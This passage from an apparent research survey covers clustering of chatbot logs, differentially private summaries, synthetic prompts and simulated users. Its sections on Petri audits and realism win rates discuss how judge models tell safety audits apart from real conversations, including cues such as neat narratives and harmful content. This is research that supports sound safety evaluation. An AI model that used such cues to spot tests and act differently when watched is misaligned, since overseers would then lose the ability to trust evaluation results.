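Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shows what clustering can add to a fixed taxonomy, because they applied both clustering and OpenAI's taxonomy to the same 202,590 ChatGPT conversations. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a site that offers small paid tasks online. The longest chat histories ran from December 2022 to February 2026, and a script on the users' computers removed names and contact details before upload.

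For the fixed taxonomy, GPT-5-mini classified conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics. For the open clustering, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treated each country separately. They used k-means to make 500 small clusters, then merged similar ones with a second algorithm. They looked for natural stopping points in the resulting tree, aiming for about 50 topics per country, and got between 36 (Brazil) and 53 (Pakistan). GPT-4o-mini drafted the titles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and the researchers reviewed the results. Between 5% and 9% of each country's conversations were left without a topic, mostly because they were very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code.

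OpenAI's taxonomy made these users look much like ChatGPT's users worldwide. The clusters showed more local differences:

| Country | Some of the largest clusters (share of conversations) |
|---|---|
| India | Health and wellness (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Brazil | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection and emotional conversations (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

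The fixed taxonomy detected some of this. OpenAI's topics include translation, health and self-care, and relationships and personal reflection, and in the classifier's results Pakistan ranked first for translation and Brazil first for health. For these uses, clustering mainly added detail, such as which languages people were translating between. OpenAI's list has no topic for religious questions, which stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan, or for earning money online, so these are clearer discoveries. Earning money online is probably overrepresented, however, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people who were already doing this.

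The shares also depend on how far clusters are merged. Health made up 9.2% of Brazilian conversations as a single cluster, but 17.3% after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella combined clusters into ten broad themes by matching keywords in the clusters' titles. Brazil's average topic was about 50% larger than Pakistan's because Brazil had fewer topics. A use missing from one country's largest clusters may therefore be just as common there but split between several smaller ones.

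### The cost of a formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy depends partly on models following instructions, so nobody can calculate the most that its output could reveal. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit instead. It adds random noise so that the output would be nearly as likely if any one conversation were missing. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs S:

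Pr(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output from D′ is in S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. If δ, a small allowance for failure, is ignored, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, but by as much as a factor of 148 when ε is 5.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Like Clio, it summarizes and embeds each conversation, but it adds noise when choosing the cluster centres. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. For each sampled conversation in the remaining clusters, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone.

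This procedure can even describe conversations that don't exist. If noise lifts an empty cluster above the threshold, Urania fills it with random keywords.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio it also captured. They also showed a model judge individual conversations with both tools' summaries and asked which was better. The budgets below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list:

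| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics captured | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

Urania missed 9% of the topics even without noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics disappeared, but rare ones were probably most at risk, since the same amount of noise affects a small cluster more than a large one.

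The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of good topic coverage, because the judge saw one conversation at a time and couldn't detect that most topics were missing from the whole. It also gave both tools' summaries an average score below 1.4 out of 5. The high setting isn't especially private either. An ε of 5 is a loose limit, and it applies to a single conversation, so someone with a hundred conversations in the dataset gets much weaker protection.

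Such descriptions lose information through summarising as well as through noise. When Chen and colleagues had a model answer factual questions about WildChat from Urania's output, it got 6% right with an ε of 1 and only 7% with an ε of 10, which requires less noise. If noise were the main problem, accuracy should have risen more. The questions concerned fine details and combinations of attributes, which cluster summaries rarely record, so a model using Clio's output would probably do badly on them too.

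SHIP, Chen and colleagues' own method, starts from the questions that analysts want to answer. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as the task and the requested format, and SHIP builds a tree of categories for each attribute. It then releases a synthetic table that approximately preserves how often the categories occur together. SHIP raised accuracy on WildChat to between 53% and 63%, although Chen and colleagues caution that their reference answers also used three-level taxonomies, which may favour SHIP.

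More detail requires more noise because SHIP divides its budget among all the attributes and levels. Four attributes with three levels each need about 3.5 times as much noise in every count as one attribute with one level, so more rare categories fall below the threshold. SHIP partly compensates by having a model suggest categories likely to be missing. This can recover uses that a model would guess, but not the unexpected uses that clustering is mainly meant to find.

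Google has also applied Urania to its own traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...*, analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. They kept the total ε for their statistics to at most 0.04 and excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A use that made up 0.01% of this sample would pass this minimum, with about 210 conversations. But the study had only about 830 clusters, or one for every 2,500 conversations, so such a use would probably be hidden in a larger cluster.

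Tucker-Ray and colleagues also removed conversations whose purpose was unclear. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched trends they had already identified from the press, social media and blogs. The remaining 375 "viral" clusters can show how people take part in known trends, but this filter would have removed any trend that nobody had yet written about.

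## Writing synthetic prompts and testing whether they pass as real

Clio writes its summaries for analysts, but a language model can also use a summary to write a synthetic user message. Researchers do this when they need thousands of test prompts and can't use the originals, usually for privacy reasons. It is fairly easy to test whether one synthetic message looks real, but harder to test whether a whole set resembles the real traffic.

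### From a prompt to a description and back

The Anthropic Fellows study *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, to briefly describe the first user message from each of many WildChat conversations. One user wanted questions "in tagalog about padrino system", meaning political patronage in the Philippines, for a lesson plan. Haiku described this as a request for discussion questions "in a non-English language about a culturally-specific topic". A second model working from this description could write a tidy request for Swahili questions about wedding customs that matches it perfectly.

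The description leaves out the language and the subject, which make up most of the request. It also doesn't show that the user typed "tagalog" in lower case and left out "the". A generator has to add such slips based on general patterns in how people type, so at best the synthetic prompts have about as many slips as the real ones, but in different places.

Pasted text is harder to restore. If the tenant pastes in a six-page lease, a one-sentence description can record that there was a lease but not what its clauses say, so the generator must either invent a lease or leave it out. The generator also tends to fill in context that the real user omitted. If somebody types "fix this" and forgets to paste anything, the chatbot has nothing to fix. But the description will probably be "a user asks for help fixing a problem", and the generator will then supply a problem. The Fellows study used only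 first messages, so it excluded follow-ups such as the tenant's "shorter".

When a model writes questions from documents, it leaves out requests that those documents can't answer. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from a university faculty's web pages with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The researchers couldn't match 49% of the students' questions to a page, because those questions were too vague or required personal details or live information. Every synthetic question had a page that answered it, because Gemini Notebook had started from the page.

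### Ways to generate the new prompt

Asking a chat model for a realistic prompt is the easiest method and usually the worst. Companies train chat models to write complete, polite answers, and the prompts these models write as users are complete and polite too. *CASTLE* (2026) tested ways of writing queries for a new search tool. When the generator had no example queries, 97.7% of the queries it wrote were nine words or longer.

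Style instructions can make synthetic prompts somewhat more realistic. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* had six models write 118,098 car searches from records of what people had looked for on Autotrader, a British marketplace. The synthetic queries averaged 17.6 words, compared with 4.8 for real ones, and 0.9% had one or two words, compared with 47.3% of real ones. Telling the models to write fragments or noun phrases brought the queries closer to real traffic, but the models then tended to drop words such as "under", so a search for a car under £10,000 might include the price without saying it was a maximum.

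Paid annotators weren't much better at imitating users. Nine of them wrote 1,214 queries for the same study, averaging 14.3 words, and only 0.4% had one or two words. Most were responding to a written scenario that listed what an imaginary buyer wanted, so they included all of it in their queries.

Examples of real queries help more than instructions do. *CASTLE* started its generator with queries from a survey, and the output resembled real users' queries much more closely than the comparison methods' output did. One version of the prompt best matched what people asked for and another best matched their brevity, so the production system mixes the two.

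A base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, can make better use of examples. It continues whatever text it receives, so after a long list of descriptions, each followed by a real user's message, it tends to write another message in the same careless style. Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on thousands of such pairs.

The Fellows researchers compared all of these approaches on 100 WildChat prompts that they had kept out of training. Haiku wrote prompts first from the descriptions alone, then with many real examples as well. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, worked from many examples without further training. The researchers also fine-tuned two other base models, Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. They then showed Claude Opus 4.5 each synthetic prompt beside the real prompt with the same description and asked it to pick the real one.

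All three base models fooled the judge much more often than Haiku did, even when Haiku had examples. This suggests that assistant training is the main obstacle, although the models also differ in size and maker. *BARE* (2025) avoided both differences by comparing the base and chat versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, though it measured variety instead of realism. In 500 attempts at writing newsgroup posts, the base version covered 19 of 20 topics and the chat version covered 14.

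A generator could write a realistic prompt that ignores the description. The Opus judge couldn't penalize this because it saw only the two prompts, so a model separately checked whether each prompt matched its description. The fine-tuned generators did better than Llama 405B on this check, and DeepSeek did best.

All the generators did worse on instructions for coding agents, which are rare in WildChat. The researchers tested them on 45 prompts from one team member's use of Claude Code. DeepSeek again did best, while Llama 405B handled the change poorly. But with 45 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the prompts reflect one person's habits. Even the test on 100 WildChat prompts has a margin of about 10 points.

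The researchers also tried training a generator directly against a discriminator, both starting as copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the generator to write prompts that the discriminator would classify as real, and the discriminator to tell those prompts from real ones. The training never stabilized, and they soon abandoned it, partly because the simpler generators already seemed good enough.

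### Better first messages in Petri

The work was meant to improve Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another by inventing a scenario and playing the user. The researchers let the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, send a description to Llama 405B and choose one of several drafts to use. They ran ten audits for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For comparison, they picked 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation.

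As the first section mentioned, the win rate of the opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, but complete transcripts looked no more real than before. The judge, also Sonnet 4.5, wrote out its reasoning, and another model recorded which giveaways it cited when it correctly identified the audit. Citations of unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% of these cases to 7%, so the tool fixed what it was designed to fix. But the judge kept citing harmful scenarios and stories that were too neat. In one case, its reasoning was that people in a mental health crisis rarely follow "such a neat narrative arc".

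The judge's complaint about neat stories deserves more weight than its complaint about harmful content. When it mistook a real WildChat conversation for the audit, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. The suspicion of harmful content is therefore largely the judge's bias, while neatness does distinguish audits from real conversations. That neatness comes from how the simulated user behaves in later turns, so writing better single messages can't remove it.

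The study is small. If the judge saw every possible pairing, 50 audits and 25 real conversations give 1,250 comparisons, but these aren't independent because they share five scenarios and the same 25 conversations. The rise in the first-message win rate is probably too large to be chance. The lack of improvement in full transcripts is less certain, and it applies only to sycophancy audits with this auditor.

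Just showing the auditor real messages helps even less. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Sonnet a file of WildChat prompts for inspiration, and the first messages it wrote barely improved. Haiku had also made poor use of examples. Real materials helped much more in coding audits, where the auditor otherwise has to invent a whole working environment. Supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

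*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a later method that applies to every message the auditor sends. The audited model criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it, and the audited model picks the most realistic version. This tripled the win rate for three of four models, though the rate stayed below 50%. The same model also judged the final transcripts, so some of the gain may come from tailoring messages to what that model rates as realistic. Early experiments with other judges still found improvements.

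### What a win rate can establish

A synthetic set can reach a 50% win rate and still differ greatly from real traffic, as the thousand copies of the tenant's message did. Suppose real traffic is again 50% advice, 30% writing and 20% code, and a generator picks one real message at random and repeats it forever. Its win rate against any judge who sees one pair at a time will be exactly 50%, averaged over the messages it might have picked. If the message asks for advice, the synthetic shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, which differ from the real shares by 50, 30 and 20 points. The total variation distance is therefore 50 points.

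The Fellows researchers' test on held-out prompts doesn't measure the mix of topics, by design, since both messages in a pair share a description. That is sensible when the descriptions come from a fair sample of the traffic, because the synthetic prompts then have roughly the right mix of topics. But a good score doesn't show whether the sample was fair.

A low win rate can also be misleading, because the judge model may be biased. Kissane and colleagues ran the test on pairs of real conversations, and Sonnet consistently judged the harmful WildChat ones less realistic. A perfect copy of a real harmful request would therefore score below 50% against ordinary messages. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the result also depends on which model is the judge.

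The order of the two texts also affects the judge's choice. In *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon placed the same ten audit transcripts first and then second in each pair. Their win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher in second place with Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Averaging over both orders removes this effect, but pairwise results can still disagree with individual scores. Sonnet's pairwise choices gave the audits win rates of 28% to 45%, yet when it scored each transcript alone, every audit scored below every real conversation.

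Sonnet judged the Petri results, so the 47% figure is a doubtful measure of how real the messages look. The rise from 23% is more reliable if the researchers presented the pairs the same way each time.

#### People as judges

Tests with human judges don't show conclusively whether synthetic prompts pass as real. In *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026) grouped short search queries by topic and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each group into a longer request of two or three sentences, called a narrative. Each model also rewrote the other's narratives, and a person chose the best of the four versions. For the test, GPT-5 restyled the narratives to match a set people had written for a 2006 search competition, in which every request begins with something like "The analyst is interested in".

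Three people labelled 25 automated and 25 human narratives. The majority judged 11 of the automated ones (44%) and 19 of the human ones (76%) to be human. Upadhyay and colleagues report no statistically significant difference (p = 0.07) and describe the automated narratives as often indistinguishable from human ones. But the sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 25 narratives, the true share of automated ones that pass as human could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. Counting "not sure" as "not human" also changes p to about 0.04, which would make the difference significant.

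The labellers also relied on the wrong clues. They often mistook automated narratives for human ones because they were coherent and well organized, but these traits are more typical of a chat model's writing than of most people's. The restyled narratives used far fewer conjunctions and connecting punctuation marks than the human ones. Based on the test statistics that Upadhyay and colleagues report, a program that only counted these connectors would pick out the human narrative in about 94% of pairs.

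The comparison is also weak evidence about user traffic. The human narratives came from a formal exercise two decades ago and resemble briefings for an intelligence agency, a style few people use with a chatbot.

### Testing the whole set

Comparing topic shares, as in the example above, is the simplest test of a whole set, but it needs a taxonomy.

Precision and recall can be measured with embeddings instead of the taxonomy. Precision is the share of synthetic messages that have a real message nearby in the embedding space. Recall, or coverage, is the share of real messages that have a synthetic one nearby. The analyst chooses the distance that counts as nearby, and any generator will score well if that distance is large enough.

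A trained classifier, like the one Suh and Chang used to tell public datasets apart, makes the fewest assumptions. Unlike a judge who sees one pair, it learns what the generator does repeatedly. With equal numbers from each set, its best possible accuracy depends directly on the total variation distance:

best accuracy = 1/2 + distance / 2

In the example with one repeated message, a classifier given only the topic can reach 75% accuracy (0.5 + 0.5 / 2) by labeling every request for advice synthetic and everything else real. This correctly labels all the synthetic messages and half of the real ones. A classifier given the full text will approach 100%, because it soon learns to recognize the repeated message.

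The tests catch different faults, as two bad generators show. One repeats a single real request for advice. The other gets every topic right but writes only polite, complete sentences:

| Test | One real message, repeated | Right topics, always polite |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in pairs | About 50% | Well below 50% |
| Distance between topic shares | 50 points | 0 points |
| Precision | 100% | High |
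| Recall | Near 0% | High |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier | Near 100% | High |

Precision and recall can fail to detect that a generator's prompts are too polite, because many embeddings are designed to ignore surface differences between texts with the same meaning. Only the trained classifier detects both faults. But it also detects trivial differences, such as a different style of quotation mark, so its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Suh and Chang's classifier could usually separate two datasets even when real people had written both. A fairer target for a synthetic set is the score from comparing real data with other real data, like the one Mehri and colleagues used for simulated users.

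### How narrow model-written prompts are

Most direct comparisons find that synthetic prompts vary less than real ones. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* measured how tightly each set of car searches clusters in embedding space, with higher numbers meaning less variety. Real traffic scored 2,407, and queries written by nine paid annotators scored 3,233. The nine synthetic sets scored between 3,641 and 3,869, so even the most varied way of prompting produced less variety than the annotators did.

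*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) similarly found that conversations a model wrote from scratch formed several dense clusters, apart from the real data. When a model rewrote real records one by one to remove unwanted content, the result was slightly more varied than the originals. Rewriting keeps more of each original because it doesn't first reduce the record to a one-line description. But it requires access to the records, which outsiders usually lack.

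Real data was not always more varied than synthetic data in two studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the average difference between prompts in samples of 10,000 from several datasets. WildChat scored 0.93, and two fully synthetic sets, Magpie and WebR-Pro, scored 0.92 and 0.93. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared personal attributes that a model had extracted from conversations. The attributes of randomly chosen WildChat users weren't necessarily more varied than those of synthetic users, although the researchers could select 5,000 WildChat users whose attributes were.

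The first result is weaker than it looks because average difference is a poor measure of coverage. If 14 prompts were so unrelated that their embeddings had a similarity of zero, and each were copied about 700 times, the resulting 10,000 prompts would also score 0.93. The second result is stronger evidence against the idea that real users are always more varied, but WildChat is an unusual collection with a lot of repetition.

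A varied set of synthetic questions can still differ from what real users ask. The university's synthetic questions were spread too evenly across categories. Their three largest categories made up 37.3% of the set, compared with 59.0% for the students' questions. The share of questions about internships was about four times as high as in the students' set, and no synthetic questions fell in the academic calendar category, which accounted for 7.5% of what students asked. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of category shares was 0.203.

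Writing more questions wouldn't have added the subjects the synthetic set lacked. Random samples of just 165 synthetic questions covered 93% of the full set's categories, and their category shares had an average divergence of only 0.016 from the full set's. More questions only spread the set over more web pages.

### What the gap does to test results

Systems usually score higher on synthetic prompts than on real ones. The university's search system placed the right page among its first five results for 82% to 90% of synthetic questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of answerable questions from students. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher scores on synthetic queries for search systems from a 2023 competition.

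Rankings from synthetic queries are more reliable than scores, but not always reliable enough for choosing a system. Rahmani and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between the rankings from real and synthetic queries, with some bias toward systems built on the model that wrote the queries. They had only 31 synthetic queries. At the university, a configuration that added keyword matching ranked first on the synthetic questions because they were long and contained many keywords. On the students' short questions, it was no better than the others and took eight times as long as the fastest.

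The largest reported gap between synthetic and real queries is partly due to different definitions of needing help. *The Coverage Illusion* concludes that, based on synthetic queries, over 90% of queries to the Danish national encyclopedia need a language model's help to find sources, while only 27.8% of real ones do. The 27.8% counts real queries for which ordinary search found nothing. Judging by the study's own coverage figures, roughly 40% of the synthetic keyword queries needed help by that standard, so they still exaggerate the need, but by much less than the reported gap.

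### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

A generator fine-tuned on private messages may memorize some of them, and repeating them would raise its score on a realism test. Differential privacy, which Urania guarantees, limits this risk.

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) addresses both the single message and the whole set. It fine-tunes a model on users' instructions with enough noise to meet the privacy guarantee, then uses the model to write many new ones. It also computes a noisy count of how the real instructions are distributed and resamples the synthetic ones to match. The resampling can correct the proportions only among the kinds of instruction the model wrote.

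*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic messages without collecting the real ones. Each user's device turns one message into an embedding and finds which cell of a grid the embedding falls into. The method discards cells with too few messages. For each remaining cell, two servers jointly compute a noisy average of the embeddings, and a model converts that average back into text. GPT-2, an old and small language model, then writes variations on that text.

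They tested the method on LMSYS-Chat, among other datasets. With an ε of 8, precision was 96% and recall was 87%, and removing the noise made almost no difference. But the standard for "nearby" was loose. The synthetic texts were on average 0.56 from the closest real message, while common messages in LMSYS were only 0.06 from their nearest neighbours. The 0.06 distance suggests that many common messages are near copies, which fits the repetition Suh and Chang found in the dataset.

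The recall figure also counts only common messages, those with at least 100 close neighbours. Bao and colleagues exclude rarer ones because a synthetic text that resembles one person's unusual message could expose that person even when the formal guarantee holds. Coverage can be much lower when rarer texts are counted. On two other collections, the output covered 97% and 39% of the common texts, but only 41% and 3.9% of all texts.

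The synthetic texts are also less varied, since each cell yields one average text and some rewordings of it. On a set of Yelp reviews, synthetic texts within a cell overlapped in wording much more than real ones did, even without noise and with GPT-2 at the most varied setting the researchers tried.

Such a set may be a reasonable substitute for logs that nobody is allowed to read when the requests are common, but it is a poor source of rare and dangerous requests. The 100 messages in a million about secretly stopping a prescribed medicine would meet the threshold only if all of them were worded similarly enough to count as neighbours. Otherwise, a safety test built from the set might never include the question.

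## Simulating users over whole conversations

Synthetic prompts like those in the Fellows study test only a chatbot's first reply. Some of the failures that most worry safety researchers, such as a chatbot gradually coming to endorse a user's delusion, take many turns to develop. Testing for them requires many user messages, which an LLM simulating the user can write cheaply. But each simulated message depends on the chatbot's previous reply, so a small departure from what a real person would type can change the rest of the conversation.

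### How a simulated user works

Researchers often give a simulated user a goal that summarizes what somebody wanted in a real conversation. They may add a persona, such as a nurse who is short of money. The simulated user and the chatbot then take turns until the simulated user produces a stop signal or the conversation reaches a limit.

The model playing the user is usually an ordinary chat model with a prompt, but chat models are trained to write the assistant's side of a conversation. When Liu and colleagues used GPT models as simulated users, the models kept to the role better if the researchers swapped the labels, so that the chatbot's replies were marked as "user" messages and the simulated user's messages as "assistant" messages.

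The alternative is to train a model on users' messages. Tarek Naous and colleagues did this with WildChat to make UserLM, and Suh and Chang followed the same method. A language model first summarizes the user's intent in each logged conversation. The model being trained then receives that summary and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the user's next message. After the user's last message, the correct prediction is an end-of-conversation marker, so the model also learns when users leave.

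UserLM still needs limits on its output. Its recommended settings ban "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, block exact repeats, and reject any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. The length limits would reject both the tenant's one-word "shorter" and a pasted lease.

### Wordier, more open and easier to please

Liu and colleagues built RealSim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones on the same tasks. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, covering 16 subjects, in which the user sent at least four messages about one task. They compared the simulated and real users on message length, intent, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal disclosures, apparent knowledge, writing style, and errors.

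The seven simulated users were UserLM and three chat models, with each chat model tested first with a generic persona ("a human user") and then with one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The table's last two columns give total variation distances from real users, so lower is better. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the generic persona.

| | Words per conversation | Distance on feedback | Distance on disclosure |
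|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 / 524 | 45.4 / 45.3 | 49.6 / 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 / 2,102 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 58.0 / 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 / 412 | 27.6 / 25.4 | 57.9 / 89.0 |

Detailed personas made every chat model wordier and its disclosures less realistic. The models seem to try to cover everything in the biography, whereas real people leave most of their lives out of their messages. The extra detail makes the chatbot's job easier. For example, the chatbot doesn't need to ask how long a tenancy has lasted if the simulated tenant has already volunteered it.

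The chat models praised the chatbot more and complained less than real users did, and their requests were often different. Real users applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a CV, while GPT-4o-mini generated requests for advice on improving one.

UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, although it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the dataset it was trained on. It also missed differences between topics, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs than when thinking up brand names.

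Some of the gap in feedback may exist because the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while many of the real users had talked to older, weaker models that probably gave them more to complain about. This difference in models can't explain why GPT-5.2 wrote at least four times as much as the real users did. RealSim also can't test whether simulated users give up early enough, since it excludes real users who left after a message or two and forces simulated ones to stay for four turns.

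### What easier users do to a success rate

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customer with the same chatbot. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles returns. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulated user with the highest success rate would expect a failure rate of 22.2%, about 40% lower than the 36.4% that people experienced.

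The transcripts suggest this is because GPT-4o writes fuller, more helpful messages than people do. When asked for a name and postcode to return an air purifier, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the agent could do.

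Even the human figure may be too high. The participants were paid to play customers, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which they seemed to make little effort, but many real customers are distracted. The definition of success is also questionable, because τ-bench only checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. The study is therefore better evidence that simulated users inflate the score than it is of how many customers would be satisfied.

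UserLM and three other models trained to imitate people erred in the opposite direction. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following detailed instructions, and UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. On an index of resemblance to people, UserLM scored 62.0 out of 100 and the best chat model scored 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

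The tasks here were very different from those in RealSim, where UserLM did best, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Few WildChat users have an order number and a list of conditions to keep to, so a simulated user that works for open-ended chat may be poor at playing an airline passenger.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors could partly cancel, so an accurate average wouldn't show that the simulation was accurate at each level of difficulty. The simulated users also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English less well than other groups.

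Asking simulated users to be more difficult didn't work well. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of messages with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

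### Pushing back for the wrong reasons

Simulated users aren't always too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched WildChat for replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Huang gave simulated users the conversation up to that point and compared their next message with the real user's. A language model judged whether each message pushed back, by disputing what the chatbot had said or insisting on the user's position.

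| Messages that push back, per cent | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the chatbot disagreed with them as when it didn't. Disagreement made no difference to how often Luna pushed back. It affected Sonnet and Opus about as much as it affected real users, but both models pushed back far more often than real users whether or not the chatbot disagreed. The results for these two Claude models come from only about 200 conversations.

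Luna's reactions depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right, as judged by another model. When the chatbot challenged the user, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if the chatbot's position was judged correct and 49% if it was judged incorrect. When the chatbot agreed with the user, the figures were 16% and 58%. In both cases, real users pushed back only about five percentage points more often when the chatbot was judged incorrect. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, which was meant to be playing that user, attacked it.

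This is a serious problem for tests of sycophancy, which are supposed to measure whether a chatbot gives in to a user who is merely insistent. Luna would pressure the chatbot mainly when it was wrong, and a chatbot that is wrong should give in.

The finding about disagreement is less certain than the one about correctness. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the chatbot had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), which Huang didn't count as pushing back. If half of those messages were really pushing back, Luna's shortfall in sensitivity would shrink from 12 points to about 5, and if all of them were, it would disappear. Nobody labelled the messages by hand using Huang's definitions. But under every definition Huang tried, Luna responded more to correctness than real users did.

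Showing Luna real replies from similar situations didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown brought the overall difference close to that of real users, but mainly because Luna stopped correcting its own side. It still disputed challenges it considered wrong.

### Keeping an assistant's habits

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated users get their cooperative manner from the language models that play them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

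They selected 720 LMSYS dialogues, spread evenly over 24 topics, and had the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B write about each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Another model's ratings were used to discard reflections that didn't fit the role. Because each pair concerns the same dialogue, subtracting the activations cancels much of the subject matter and leaves the difference between the roles:

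user direction = average of (activations as user − activations as assistant)

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it writes. Jeong and colleagues scored requests from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a real user's, with higher scores for short, casual messages that don't give all the details at once. At the layer they chose for most of their tests, strong steering raised the average score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. The user direction pointed modestly away from most assistant traits, including "cooperative" and "accommodating".

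So the model represents the two roles differently, and its ordinary output is close to the assistant's end. This fits the idea that a prompt to act as a user only partly overrides the default. To show that assistant training created the default, one would also want the same measurements from a base model. The Fellows study found that base models wrote more convincing first messages, which is some indirect support for that explanation.

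However, steering can make simulated users less realistic. Jeong and colleagues tested it on simulated students in maths tutoring. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for simulated students without steering and 57.2% with strong steering. Real students made mistakes in 9.7% of their messages, compared with 12.7% for simulated students without steering and 24.7% with strong steering. When the model had a profile of one student's writing style, strong steering also lowered its similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5.

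Steering was no better at predicting when users end a conversation. On WildChat conversations that lasted eight turns, the model picked the correct final turn at most 5.9% of the time. Stronger steering mostly made it end the conversation too early.

Without steering, measured activity along the user direction fell as conversations went on, which suggests that simulated users drift back toward the assistant's role. In a 40-message test, the simulated user may therefore be least realistic at the end, when slow-building failures should appear.

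### Reacting to a bad chatbot

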